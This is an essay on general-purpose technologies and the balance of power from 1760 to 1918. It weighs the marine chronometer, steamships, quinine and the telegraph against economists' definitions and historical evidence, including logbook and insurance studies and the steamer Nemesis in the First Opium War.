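# General-purpose technologies and the balance of power, from the marine chronometer to the telegraph

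## Which of these inventions are general-purpose technologies, and what counts as a shift in the balance of power?

Between about 1760 and 1918 the states of Europe, Britain above all, acquired the means to trade, govern and fight in places many weeks' sail from home. Four inventions recur in histories of how they did it: the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to help fix a ship's position at sea; the steamship; quinine, a malaria drug extracted from the bark of a South American tree; and the electric telegraph. Guns recur too, and are more famous. The Maxim gun, which Hiram Maxim demonstrated in 1884, fired about 600 rounds a minute and became an emblem of colonial conquest. A column with Maxim guns could break an army many times its size. In much of tropical Africa, though, malaria could kill or disable a large part of that column before it met any army, unless the men took quinine.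 It is not obvious whether the Maxim gun or quinine did more to extend European power.

Broad advances in transport, communication and medicine may have mattered more to the balance of power than any particular weapon. Testing this claim requires defining "broad advance" without assuming the conclusion, and specifying whose power is supposed to have grown.

### The definition and its tests

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a paper that circulated from 1992 and was published in 1995. They wanted to explain long-run economic growth, much of which they thought came from a handful of technologies in each period. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, summarised their idea as three tests: the technology is widely used, it can keep improving technically, and it enables complementary innovation in the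 sectors that apply it. A complementary innovation is a further invention, skill or form of organisation without which the technology yields little. Electric power in factories is the usual example. Much of the gain came after engineers gave each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of production instead of crowding those that used the most power around a central drive shaft.

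Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar drew up the best-known list in their book *Economic Transformations* (2005). To qualify, an invention had to be recognisable as a single technology, start with much room for improvement, spread across the economy, acquire many uses and spill over into other techniques. Twenty-four technologies met these conditions: the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron, the water wheel, the three-masted sailing ship, printing, the steam engine, the factory system, the railway, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine, electricity, the motor vehicle, the airplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology. The entries from the steam engine to electricity date from the late eighteenth to the late nineteenth century. The chronometer,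 quinine and the telegraph have no entries of their own.

The same three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, later expanded their list to six conditions, set out in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. On their account, a general-purpose technology develops together with a cluster of supporting techniques and makes a further cluster of inventions possible. Some of the inventions that follow from it transform society and politics. It has no close substitutes, it has a wide array of applications, and it starts out crude and grows more complex. They also include a technology with one generic function, such as carrying things, if most of the economy relies on it. The ship and the railway therefore qualify, though a stricter definition that required many different uses would exclude them.

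They also leave a technology's effect on economic growth out of the definition, though some other economists include it. Their example is the laser. Shops, hospitals and observatories all use lasers, yet the laser caused little upheaval because it fitted the existing economy. The definition should leave out effects on the balance of power for the same reason. If a technology counted as general-purpose only once it had made states rise or fall, the claim that such technologies make states rise or fall would be true by definition, and no historical case could refute it.

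### Four inventions against the tests

A steam engine turns the heat of burning coal into motion, and by the middle of the nineteenth century steam engines were pumping mines, spinning cotton, pulling trains and driving ships. Engineers kept improving them for well over a century after 1769, when James Watt patented his separate condenser, a vessel that cooled the spent steam without cooling the cylinder. Railways and steam-driven factories grew up around the engine. Steam passes all three of Bresnahan's tests, but the timing of its effects is less certain. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, used growth accounting, which divides output growth among its sources, to estimate steam's contribution in Britain. He found that it contributed little before 1830 and had its peak effect about a hundred years after Watt's patent, once high-pressure engines spread after 1850. Lipsey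 and his co-authors also treat steam as a minor factor in the Industrial Revolution of 1760 to 1830. A British lead in steam around 1800 was therefore still worth fairly little, and it probably explains little of how Britain outlasted Napoleon.

The steamship has one generic function, so it meets only the wider definition, but it meets that one easily. It carried freight, mail, migrants, troops and guns. Shipbuilders replaced paddles with screws and wood with iron and then steel, and coaling stations and canals followed. The steamship fits the condition of having no close substitutes least well, since sailing ships went on carrying bulk cargo across the oceans for decades after steam arrived. But a sailing ship could not make its way up the Niger or the Yangtze against the current, or keep a timetable in a calm. Steam did most for power projection (the ability to move, supply and command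 forces far from home) in those settings.

The telegraph sends coded pulses of electric current along a wire. Bekar and his co-authors treat it as an early use of electricity, which would make it the first important application of a general-purpose technology rather than a separate one. Judged by itself, the telegraph still qualifies on the wider definition. Governments, newspapers, merchants, armies and railways all used it, engineers extended it from overland lines to undersea cables, and news agencies and faster commodity markets developed around it. In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) objected that a printing press only reproduces information, whereas electric power or a microprocessor enters directly into the making of other goods. The same objection could be made to the telegraph, but it is weaker there because railway companies used telegraph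 messages to keep trains apart on a shared track, which made the messages an input to the service.

The chronometer is a harder case. Aboard ship, it keeps the time at a known reference point. The Earth turns fifteen degrees an hour, so a navigator who finds the ship's local time two hours behind the clock is thirty degrees west of that point. Sailors and surveyors depended on the chronometer, and it led to better charts, but most of its effects stayed within navigation and mapping. The basic design had largely settled by about 1800, after which makers worked mainly on cost and regularity. It also had a substitute, since a navigator could find the time at the reference point by measuring the Moon's angle from the Sun or a star and working through tables. In their example of the three-masted ship, Bekar and colleagues list timekeeping techniques among the technologies that developed to support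 it. The chronometer seems to belong there, as a component of a larger system. Someone could argue that precise timekeeping in general, from factory clocks to railway time, is a general-purpose technology, but that category is much broader than the marine chronometer.

Quinine is clearly not a general-purpose technology. It does one job, suppressing the malaria parasite in the blood. Growers improved the supply of bark and chemists improved the purity of the drug, but quinine itself had little room for further development. Its most famous contribution to another technology was accidental. In 1856 the chemist William Perkin, trying to make quinine artificially, made a purple dye instead and helped to found the synthetic dye industry.

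Quinine is better called an "enabling tool", an invention that does a single thing but removes an obstacle to many activities. By helping them survive malaria, it let soldiers, traders, missionaries and officials do in malarial regions what they already did elsewhere. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough parallel from economics. It contrasts general-purpose technologies with inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity as they spread but, once the market is saturated, leave it at a higher level and growing no faster than before. Quinine plausibly affected death rates in the same way. The reduction could have been large, but once every European in the tropics took quinine properly, it could lower death rates no further.

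### Is the category too loose?

In 2011 the economic historian Alexander Field doubted that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. Bekar and colleagues quote his two counterexamples. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, has a single purpose but arguably had enormous consequences, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but barely matters. Field also asked whether steam, electricity and computing have enough history in common to share a category. Mokyr had raised a similar objection in 2006, asking why the list includes ships but leaves out screws, which go into almost every machine.

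Bekar and colleagues reply that generality comes in degrees, and that economists often divide a continuous range into classes. For example, "oligopoly" and "competitive market" are useful terms even though nobody can say exactly how many firms separate the two. Bekar and colleagues say pens and screws do not qualify as general-purpose technologies because both have close substitutes. They agree that a narrow invention such as the cotton gin can have some of the same effects as a general one.

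The condition about substitutes is weak. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject it because almost everything called a general-purpose technology has substitutes of some kind. Even electricity competed with gas for the household market in the 1930s. Their definition keeps scope for improvement, variety of uses and several kinds of complementarity. The felt-tipped pen still doesn't qualify, since hardly anyone has built a further invention on it. The screw is a harder case, and a reader could fairly argue that it does qualify.

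Patent citations have not settled the matter either. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used them to measure how general electricity was, and found electrical patents less general than chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues make a good reply, that many of the chemical inventions depended on electricity without citing any electrical patent. They also argue that failing to find the six characteristics in a technology can never quite prove that it lacks them. That is harder to accept, because a classification is less useful if evidence can support it but hardly ever overturn it.

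As Field's point about the cotton gin shows, whether an invention is general-purpose is a separate question from whether it was important. Quinine could turn out to matter more than the telegraph in a given place without being any more general. If a technology is general-purpose, it should take decades to show its full effect, benefit states that adopt it widely, and yield little to a state that buys the machine but lacks the skills and organisation that go with it. These expectations can be checked against the record, and the slow growth of steam's contribution fits the first.

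### Two balances of power

"The balance of power" usually means the distribution of economic and military strength among states, and writers on this period use it for two distributions. One is the balance among the great powers, the states able to compete militarily and economically with any other. For most of the nineteenth century these were Britain, France, Russia, Austria and Prussia, with a united Germany replacing Prussia from 1871 and the United States and Japan joining later. The other is the balance between Europe and the societies it colonised in Africa and Asia. Strength in either sense is relative. If steam doubles the naval strength of both Britain and France, the ratio between their navies stays the same, but each navy's strength doubles relative to that of a China without steamers.

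Quinine comes close to this pure case. In peacetime any European government could buy it, and by the end of the century Dutch plantations in Java grew most of the world's cinchona bark. Whatever it did for Europeans in Africa, it gave Britain no lasting edge over France or Germany. Railways could do the opposite. In 1866 Prussia moved its troops to the Austrian frontier along five railway lines while Austria had one, and Prussia won the war in seven weeks. That victory changed the balance of power within Europe but had almost no effect on Europe's position in Africa or Asia.

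A single technology could push the two balances in different directions. In 1859 France launched the *Gloire*, an armoured steam warship that threatened to make Britain's large wooden fleet obsolete, and Britain hurried to build armoured ships of its own. For a short while, steam and iron narrowed Britain's lead over France while widening both countries' lead over China.

The two balances were sometimes linked. India, which Britain held partly with ships and telegraph cables, sent more than a million soldiers overseas in the First World War. Large parts of tropical Africa probably added much less to the strength of the states that claimed them. So a change in the map of empire is weak evidence of a change in the balance among the great powers, and historians have to show the link case by case.

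In *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter that draws on this history, Allan Dafoe calls the possession and use of mature strategic general-purpose technologies "close to a necessary condition of great power status". He offers his claims as hypotheses to question and study. Even if this one is right, it concerns which states are great powers, and something they all have cannot explain why one rose above another. That is why Jeffrey Ding (2021), in a doctoral thesis on the rise and fall of great powers, studies diffusion, the spread of a technology into use after its invention.

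### Headrick's tools of empire

The American historian Daniel Headrick is the starting point for the balance between Europe and the societies it colonised. In the late 1970s, historians of the "new imperialism", the rush for colonies late in the nineteenth century, mostly argued about motives. Some stressed markets, raw materials and outlets for investment, while others stressed rivalry between governments, naval strategy or unstable frontiers. In a 1979 article and in *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Headrick argued that they had neglected the means. Steamers and quinine let Europeans into the interior of Africa, and steamers let them up the rivers of China. Europeans won the battles with breech-loading rifles and machine guns, then tied the conquests to Europe with steamship lines, the Suez Canal, railways and submarine cables.

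In Headrick's argument, technology could lead to conquest without creating the wish for empire. A government needs a very strong reason to begin a campaign that kills thousands of Europeans and requires a great deal of money, but a quarrel over a trading post may be enough if the losses and expense are small. Motives that had long existed without much result could then produce conquests. The technologies Headrick discusses include rifles as well as medicine and ships, though, so his thesis does not directly support the idea that broad advances mattered more than weapons.

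It does invite a charge of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. That view fits the dates badly. Steam gunboats were fighting on Chinese rivers by 1841, and a British expedition up the Niger in 1854 took quinine regularly and lost no one to disease. Yet European states partitioned most of Africa only after 1880. Something besides the invention of these tools must explain the delay, perhaps European politics, better guns or the slow spread of the tools themselves.

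Headrick later conceded much of this. *Power over Peoples* (2010) covers the fifteenth century to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and describes steam, medicine and weapons as "necessary but not sufficient" for Western success. A reviewer for Connections, an online forum for historians, thought that the book at first seems to undermine *The Tools of Empire*, but judged the two complementary. In the reviewer's summary, European supremacy came late and did not last, Asian powers held Europeans to a stalemate in Asian waters for three centuries, and opponents could often copy superior technology. The reviewer corrects Headrick on many details, including a map of Africa, but trusts him most on the industrial period, the one at issue here.

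"Necessary" is still a strong word, because it implies that empire would probably not have happened without the technology. For empire in general, that is false. The East India Company had made itself the dominant power in India by 1818, before it had river gunboats, refined quinine or a telegraph. Headrick's case is much better for the interior of tropical Africa and the rivers of China, where disease or geography had kept Europeans near the coast.

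### Timeline, 1714 to 1918

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1714 | The British Parliament offers up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea |
| 1761 | John Harrison's fourth timekeeper leaves for Jamaica on its first official sea trial |
| 1769 | James Watt patents the separate condenser |
| 1807 | Robert Fulton's steamboat begins commercial service on the Hudson River |
| 1820 | Pierre-Joseph Pelletier and Joseph Caventou isolate quinine in Paris |
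| 1837 | William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone patent an electric telegraph in Britain |
| 1841 | The iron steamer *Nemesis* fights in the First Opium War |
| 1851 | A working telegraph cable links Britain and France |
| 1854 | William Baikie's expedition explores the Niger and Benue rivers with daily doses of quinine |
| 1866 | The steamship *Great Eastern* lays the first lasting Atlantic cable |
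| 1869 | The Suez Canal opens |
| 1884 | Hiram Maxim demonstrates his machine gun; the Berlin Conference on Africa begins |
| 1896 | Ethiopia defeats Italy at Adwa |
| 1902 | The Pacific cable completes a British-controlled telegraph route around the world |
| 1914 | Britain cuts Germany's submarine cables at the start of the First World War |
| 1918 | The armistice ends the fighting on the Western Front |

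## Did the marine chronometer give Britain an advantage at sea?

An eighteenth-century navigator could find latitude, the distance north or south of the equator, from the height of the noon Sun or the Pole Star. Longitude, the distance east or west, was much harder to find. The Earth turns fifteen degrees an hour, so each degree of longitude amounts to four minutes' difference in local time. A navigator could work out local time from the Sun, but until the 1750s he had no practical way of finding the time at a fixed reference point, such as Greenwich, while at sea.

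### Sailing without longitude

Most navigators made do with dead reckoning. The crew measured speed by throwing a wooden log overboard on a line, direction with a compass, and time with a sand-glass. The navigator used these measurements to estimate how far the ship had moved since the last reckoning. Each estimate carried over the errors of the one before, and a current could push a ship many miles off course without anyone noticing.

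Without a reliable way to find longitude, captains sailed north or south to the latitude of their destination, then turned east or west and held that line until they saw land. *Solving the longitude puzzle* (Miotto and Pascali, 2025) explains that ships sailing this way could not take the shortest route or look for better winds, and that they kept to a few narrow lanes where pirates and enemy warships could wait for them. A captain at the right latitude might still not know which way to turn. In 1741 George Anson was looking for the Pacific island of Juan Fernández while scurvy spread through his crew. He went west when the island lay to the east, and took more than three weeks to undo the mistake. By then scurvy had killed half the men on his flagship.

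The best-known disaster of this kind came in 1707, when a British fleet struck the Isles of Scilly and about 2,000 men died. A good clock might not have saved them. According to *Safety at Sea during the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar, 2021), the navigators had ignored a ten-degree gap between magnetic and true north, and their charts placed the islands nine miles from their real position. But the wreck helped persuade Parliament to pass the Longitude Act of 1714.

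### Three seconds a day

The Longitude Act of 1714 offered £20,000 for a method that could find longitude to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies, and smaller sums for less accurate methods. Half a degree is two minutes of time, so on a voyage of about six weeks a clock could gain or lose an average of just under three seconds a day. At the equator half a degree is 30 nautical miles, so even a winning method could leave a ship well out of sight of its calculated position.

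A clock that gained five seconds every day was still usable, because the navigator could subtract the gain. But the gain had to stay the same in heat and cold, on a rolling ship, and as the oil thickened. Pendulum clocks failed at sea, and a good pocket watch of the time could easily wander by a minute a day.

John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, worked on the problem for about thirty years. His first three sea clocks were large machines, but the fourth, H4, which he finished in 1759, was an oversized watch. It had an unusually large and heavy balance wheel, the swinging wheel that regulates a watch, and the ship's motion hardly disturbed it. On its voyage to Jamaica in 1761 and 1762, H4 was about five seconds out after 81 days, once Harrison had allowed for its usual daily rate of gain or loss. The Board of Longitude, which judged claims to the prize, objected that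 nobody had agreed the rate beforehand or knew Jamaica's longitude well enough. On a second voyage, to Barbados in 1764, the watch was about 39 seconds out after 47 days, or 0.8 seconds a day. This was a third of the permitted error and put the ship within ten nautical miles of its true position.

Harrison's one good watch, H4, did not prove that anyone else could make another. In 1766 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, tested H4 at Greenwich and reported that captains could not rely on it to find longitude within a degree over six weeks. The Board paid Harrison £10,000, and Parliament voted him another £8,750 in 1773. According to *Prior to Cook's second voyage*, the watchmaker Larcum Kendall received H4 for copying in 1767. James Cook took Kendall's copy, K1, on his second voyage to the Pacific in 1772. K1 kept going, but Quill & Pad (2024), a watch magazine, reports that the expedition's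 three timekeepers by John Arnold all stopped.

### The Moon as a clock

Harrison's chronometer had a serious competitor in the lunar-distance method. The Moon moves against the stars by roughly half a degree an hour, so its position can be used to tell the time from anywhere on Earth. A navigator measured the angle between the Moon and a star or the Sun, corrected it, and looked up the Greenwich time at which that angle would occur. In an example from Kelly and colleagues, a corrected angle of 67 degrees, 13 minutes and 3 seconds between the Moon's edge and the star Antares on 27 July 1809 meant that it was 18 minutes and 39 seconds past midnight at Greenwich.

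The lunar-distance method was cheap but difficult. Because the Moon moves so slowly against the stars, an error of one sixtieth of a degree in the measured angle between the Moon and a star puts the longitude out by nearly half a degree. The German astronomer Tobias Mayer produced accurate enough tables of the Moon's motion only in 1755, and the Board of Longitude later paid his widow £3,000. In the 1750s an expert needed about four hours for the calculations, though later tables and formulas shortened them. The method also did not work for several days around each new Moon, or when cloud hid the Moon or the star.

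Cloud interfered less with the chronometer than with lunar distances. The navigator still needed a sight of the Sun in the morning to find local time, and another at noon for the latitude used in the calculation, but he could often get both through broken cloud. Miotto therefore overstates the case in *The marine chronometer*, a summary for general readers, when he writes that it let sailors measure longitude regardless of the weather. In the full article, Miotto and Pascali found 69 chronometer readings in ships' logs that also recorded the weather, and 60 percent came from cloudy or hazy days. The sample is small, but it supports the idea that navigators could use the chronometer on days when the weather ruled out lunar distances.

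### Who had one, and when

Kendall took two years to make K1 and charged £450 for it. Arnold and his rival Thomas Earnshaw simplified the mechanism and divided the work among more workers, and by about 1790 a captain could buy a chronometer for £65 to £105. The price never collapsed as that of cotton cloth did. Davies (1978), in *The life and death of a scientific instrument*, explains that watchmakers went on building chronometers by elaborate pre-industrial methods. The instruments also lasted so long that owners rarely had to replace them, which kept demand low.

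A careful captain needed three chronometers, because if he had only two and they disagreed, he couldn't tell which was wrong. Captains in the East India Company, which ran British trade and conquest in India, could afford three. They expected to make £5,000 to £10,000 a voyage from goods they carried on their own account. Miotto and Pascali cite Simon Davidson's study of the logs of more than 580 Company voyages between 1770 and 1792. In 1780 no Company ship had a chronometer, and officers took 52 percent of their longitudes by lunar distance and the rest by dead reckoning. By 1792 they took more than 82 percent by chronometer. Some of these clocks were poor. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, Earnshaw inspected one in 1823 that a captain had failed to report as unreliable, and judged that no one could depend on it. The Company then ordered its captains to report on their chronometers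 after every voyage.

Ishibashi's *'A Place for Managing Government Chronometers'* (2013) shows that the Royal Navy was much slower to adopt them. Only 28 naval voyages carried chronometers between 1770 and 1800, most of them for exploration or other special missions. Few officers could afford their own. In 1803 a naval captain complained to Earnshaw that part of the merchant fleet was far ahead of the navy in navigation because naval officers were paid too little. Kelly and colleagues cite a figure of 7 percent for the share of British warships with a chronometer in 1802.

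The navy caught up after the Napoleonic Wars, while its budget was falling to about a quarter of the wartime level. In 1821 the Admiralty made the Royal Observatory at Greenwich its store for chronometers, and from 1822 it ran annual trials there, with prizes of £300 and £200 for the best two clocks. At least 82 makers entered over the next thirteen years, nearly all from London. The government's stock grew from 140 chronometers in 1821 to 356 in 1835, and the number of voyages with official chronometers rose from fewer than 20 a year before 1815 to more than 100 in 1831. The journey to Plymouth upset the clocks' rates, so the Admiralty opened a depot there. It ended the prizes in 1835 after makers had put their own names on other people's work.

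Ordinary merchant ships were the last to adopt the chronometer. Kelly and colleagues date general use to the 1840s or later, while Miotto and Pascali say mass adoption began in the 1830s and was complete in the 1840s. A Royal Museums Greenwich post on longitude notes that expert mariners trusted dead reckoning and took up the new methods unevenly.

France was never far behind Britain in making chronometers. Pierre Le Roy began developing his own design in Paris in the late 1750s, and the historian Rupert Gould credited him, rather than Harrison, as the effective inventor of a practical sea clock. The standard nineteenth-century chronometer had more in common with Le Roy's machine than with Harrison's H4. Ferdinand Berthoud, also in Paris, supplied clocks to the French navy. But France lacked a customer as keen as the East India Company, and by the 1820s London had dozens of competing makers.

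### What the logbooks show

Miotto and Pascali studied the chronometer's effect using more than 287,000 daily logbook entries from British, Dutch, French and Spanish ships between 1750 and 1855. Each entry gives a position, so they could work out speeds and routes. The logs don't normally show whether a ship had a chronometer, so the economists had to infer its effect from where and when sailing changed.

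Miotto and Pascali used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Suppose ships in cloudy seas sped up by 15 percent after 1800 and ships in clear seas by 10 percent. Better sails and hulls should have helped both, so the researchers would subtract the 10 and attribute the remaining 5 points to something that helped only in cloudy seas. The chronometer is a good candidate, because in clear seas navigators could already use the Moon to find their longitude. The method fails if the two groups' speeds would have diverged anyway, so Miotto and Pascali checked the decades before 1800 and found no significant divergence.

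With no further adjustment, speeds in cloudy open sea rose about 20 percent more than in clear open sea. New routes explain much of that gap. It fell to about 6 percent when each patch of ocean was compared with itself over time, and to about 4 percent with controls for wind, latitude, nationality and the individual ship.

A triple-difference estimate subtracts a second comparison of ships near the coast, where captains could fix their position from landmarks and a chronometer should have made no difference. This gives a far larger gain, about 48 percent with the full set of controls. But most of that comes from the coastal side, where ships in cloudy waters became nearly 30 percent slower after 1800 relative to ships in clear waters, a slowdown that chronometers can't explain. Fewer than 3,400 of the 228,000 entries are coastal, so the figure may reflect only a few unusual voyages. The 4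 percent estimate is a better guide to what happened on the open sea.

The route evidence is more persuasive. Before 1800, ships crossed clear patches of open ocean about twice as often as cloudy ones, and over the next half-century the gap narrowed by almost half. Nearly all the extra crossings of cloudy patches were on courses that did not follow a line of latitude. That is what one would expect if navigators no longer had to follow one to find their destination, and it is hard to see why a better hull would produce the same pattern.

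### From routes to cities and colonies

Miotto and Pascali estimated how long a round trip from Britain to each coast outside Europe would take with each method. For cloudy seas, they used a version of the large triple-difference estimate, which roughly doubled the calculated journey time of a ship without a chronometer. The estimated average round trip fell from 256 days to 187. The coasts with the largest estimated gains also had the largest falls in actual sailing times, taken from *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper. Miotto and Pascali report similar results for cities when they use the smaller estimate.

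They then compared the growth of towns on coasts that became much closer to Europe with growth on coasts that did not. A 1 percent cut in sailing time was associated with about 1.7 percent more urban population by 1850 and 4.7 percent more by 1900. They found no effect in inland areas. The article's introduction and results section give different headline shares. An earlier version, Miotto and Pascali's working paper *Solving the longitude puzzle* (2022), reported a larger effect on cities but a smaller one on sailing speed, which rose 31 percent under overcast skies in its main triple-difference estimate.

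| Estimate, for places outside Europe | 2022 working paper | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Extra coastal urban population by 1850 for a 1 percent cut in sailing time | Above 3 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Share of coastal urban growth due to the chronometer | About three quarters (nineteenth century) | More than a third (nineteenth century); about two thirds (1750 to 1850) |
| Share of all urban growth due to the chronometer | More than a third (nineteenth century) | About a fifth (nineteenth century); about 40 percent (1750 to 1850) |

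Miotto and Pascali rightly call these shares crude. One of their two sources on city size has useful figures only every fifty years, and the other fills its gaps largely by assumption. The 1.7 percent for 1850 is only marginally significant, and it is not significant with a lower threshold for what counts as a town. The effect also nearly triples after 1850, although the switch to chronometers was over by then. Cities may have kept growing once trade had begun. But the coasts that gained most include the eastern United States, south-eastern Australia and Japan, which had other reasons to grow in that half-century, such as mass migration, gold and the opening of Japanese ports. The economists allow for separate trends on each continent, but that can't remove the effects of all such local causes.

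The result most relevant to British power concerns colonies. On the coasts of Africa, Asia and Oceania, a 1 percent cut in sailing time was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the chance that Britain held a place in 1822. By 1885 the link was weaker and no longer significant, which Miotto and Pascali attribute to steam. The 1822 estimate can help rank coasts against one another, but it doesn't measure the chronometer's total effect. Sailing times fell by around 30 percent on average, which would imply a rise of more than 50 points. Britain's actual share of these coasts rose only from 3 percent in 1754 to 21 percent in 1822.

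The chronometer only partly explains the leading example, Britain's hold on Australia and New Zealand. Cook charted New Zealand and eastern Australia on his first voyage, between 1768 and 1771, without a chronometer, using lunar distances to find his longitude. The chronometer did help with the settlement that followed. The First Fleet, which sailed in 1787 to found the convict colony of New South Wales, carried the chronometer K1. The fleet's commander ordered an officer to witness the winding every noon, and the sentry at the cabin door could not leave his post until he knew it had been done. The flagship passed its longitude to the other ships, and all eleven arrived within a few days of one another.

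### Copper, charts and safer ships

Kelly and colleagues asked instead whether ocean voyages became safer. They collected peacetime insurance premiums and counted wrecks in *Lloyd's List*. Between the 1780s and the 1820s, the premium for a summer voyage from London to New York fell from 2.1 to 1.2 percent of the value insured, and for Jamaica it fell from 2.5 to 1.5 percent. The loss rate on the United States route fell from 2.4 to 1.1 percent of voyages. Loss rates rose on three routes, to the Baltic, Canada and the North Sea. Kelly and colleagues attribute the Baltic increase to traders beginning to sail in winter, and the Canadian increase to the new timber trade, which put deck cargoes on old ships. They do not explain the North Sea increase, from 0.2 to 0.4 percent.

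They credit many modest improvements. Shipowners nailed copper sheets to hulls to keep out wood-eating worms and keep off the weed that slows ships. The share of British merchant ships with copper rose from 3 percent in 1786 to 36 percent by 1830. Builders replaced the wooden brackets that joined deck to hull with iron ones. John Hamilton Moore, a former sailor, sold large, legible charts from the 1780s and a cheap manual that taught navigation through worked examples. The number of lighthouses in the United Kingdom rose from about 15 in the mid-eighteenth century to 118 in 1830.

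They reject the popular belief that the chronometer was the decisive breakthrough. It cost too much for an ordinary merchant ship and broke too often. The survey ship *Beagle* set out in 1831 with 22 chronometers, a special cabin for them and an instrument maker to look after them. It left four with another expedition, and only 11 of the remaining 18 still worked at the end of the voyage. Most wrecks also happened close to land, where good charts and lights matter more than finding longitude. Carter and Carter (2010), in *The Age of Sail*, also deny that the lack of longitude was a major cause of losses, but they attribute safer ships to mechanical propulsion. Mechanical propulsion can't explain the improvement on ocean routes, because most of it came before steamers worked them.

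Kelly and colleagues have shown that voyages became safer, but not why, and they admit that they cannot measure the effect of any single innovation. Some of the innovations they suggest were, like the chronometer, rare. Only 1 or 2 percent of larger ships in *Lloyd's Register* had iron brackets in 1818, and 18 percent of the merchant fleet had copper in 1816. If rarity rules out the chronometer, it should count against iron brackets as well. Charts, manuals and lighthouses are a better explanation because any ship could use them.

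### Can both studies be right?

For the most part, the marine chronometer gave Britain an advantage at sea. Miotto and Pascali studied the speed and routes of naval and East India Company ships, including some of the earliest adopters, up to 1855. Kelly and colleagues compared wrecks in the 1780s and the 1820s, mainly among ordinary merchant ships. A chronometer could let a Company ship cut across a cloudy ocean in 1810 and still not help a timber ship from Quebec.

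The evidence conflicts on timing. Miotto and Pascali find that ships sailed faster from the first decade of the nineteenth century and changed their routes from the 1810s. But by their own account, only the East India Company and the British and French navies used chronometers until the 1820s, and much of their data comes from Dutch and Spanish ships. Very few British warships had a chronometer in 1802. The chronometer therefore probably doesn't explain all of the early change. Better dead reckoning, which Kelly and colleagues describe in detail, might explain some of it. Historians could test this by matching the logbooks to the Admiralty's chronometer ledgers, which Ishibashi used, and comparing ships with and without a chronometer.

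Chronometers also had an indirect effect that neither study measures. Kelly and colleagues accept that chart-makers needed precise longitudes. John Ross took thirteen chronometers to the Arctic in 1818, and William Owen took eight to survey the coasts of Africa from 1821. The instruments enabled them to draw charts that made voyages safer for captains who never owned a chronometer.

### The advantage over rivals

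The chronometer did little to change the balance among the great powers. Britain beat the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805, when few of its warships had one. The navy spent much of that war blockading French ports, where captains could often take their position from the land. Britain already had no equal at sea by the 1820s, when the Admiralty was issuing chronometers in large numbers. Its lead in chronometers seems to have been more a result of its naval and commercial supremacy than a cause.

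France had its own chronometer makers, and Spain sent Alejandro Malaspina to the Pacific in 1789 with chronometers from both London and Paris. Any navigator with a sextant could also find longitude with the lunar tables, which Maskelyne published every year from 1767. Britain had more long voyages, richer captains and, eventually, a public system for testing and repairing chronometers. This gave it a lead in adopting them, but that lead probably made its ships only a few percent faster on cloudy routes.

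There is a stronger case that the chronometer helped Europe against the societies it colonised than that it helped Britain against its European rivals. The East India Company had an army of 260,000 in 1803 and depended on a sea route that took several months. Shorter and more predictable passages must have helped it to supply that army, although the Company had already conquered Bengal by 1765, when H4 was still the only watch of its kind. In the Pacific, chronometers made it easier for every European navy to return to small islands. Other countries could also use British surveys after the Admiralty began selling its charts to the public in 1821.

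## How did steamships change where states could fight and trade?

A good chronometer helped navigators find their position, but their ships still depended on wind. Steam engines removed that dependence, changing river warfare about thirty years before they changed most ocean trade. British forces used a steamer on the Irrawaddy River in Burma in 1824, while sailing ships still carried grain from California to Europe in the 1890s.

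### Steamers on the rivers

European navies were strongest in deep water. A ship of the line, the largest class of sailing warship, needed more than twenty feet of water and could easily run aground on the bars and mud flats at a river's mouth. Even in a deep river, a sailing ship had little room to zigzag into the wind. If the wind and current were both against it, the crew had to tow it with rowing boats or haul it from the bank, often within range of the enemy.

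Steam engines let ships travel against wind and current. Iron hulls helped them enter shallow water because they weighed less than wooden hulls of the same strength and so floated higher. The best-known example is the *Nemesis*, which served the East India Company in the First Opium War between Britain and China (1839 to 1842). It was 184 feet long but drew only six feet when fully loaded. It had a flat bottom and two sliding keels that the crew could lower in deep water to stop it drifting sideways. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, the shipbuilder John Laird built it as an experiment and privately hired its captain, William Hall, a naval officer with experience of steam.

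Hall left England in March 1840 and reached Macao in November, making the *Nemesis* the first iron steamer to round the Cape of Good Hope. The sea damaged its hull plates and a paddle wheel, and the iron disturbed its compass. On 7 January 1841, at Chuenpi on the approach to Canton, the *Nemesis* landed 600 Indian soldiers and shelled the Chinese defences while three ships of the line stayed in deeper water, according to The Victorian Web, a website on nineteenth-century Britain. The fort fell soon afterwards. The *Nemesis* then crossed the shallows to attack a group of war junks and blew one up with a rocket.

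By the end of the war Britain had 48 naval vessels on the Chinese coast, including supply and hospital ships, and 14 of them were steamers. In the summer of 1842 the steamers helped tow a fleet of more than seventy vessels up the Yangtze. British troops took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal carried grain north to Beijing, and the fleet went on to Nanjing, about 200 miles from the sea. The Chinese government then accepted Britain's terms, and its envoys signed the treaty aboard the *Cornwallis*, a ship of the line. The Victorian Web therefore goes too far in calling China's river mouths impassable to such ships. A 74-gun sailing ship could reach Nanjing with steamers to tow it and surveyors to find the channel.

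Steam was only part of the British advantage. Sailing warships did most of the damage to the main forts below Canton in February 1841, and British guns and troops were better than their opponents'. Much of what later writers say about the *Nemesis* also comes from a book based on Hall's own papers, and he had good reason to play up his ship's role. Without steamers, Britain could probably still have captured ports along the coast, but it would have been much less likely to get so large a fleet to Nanjing in one summer. The Chinese government gave way only after that fleet had blocked the Grand Canal.

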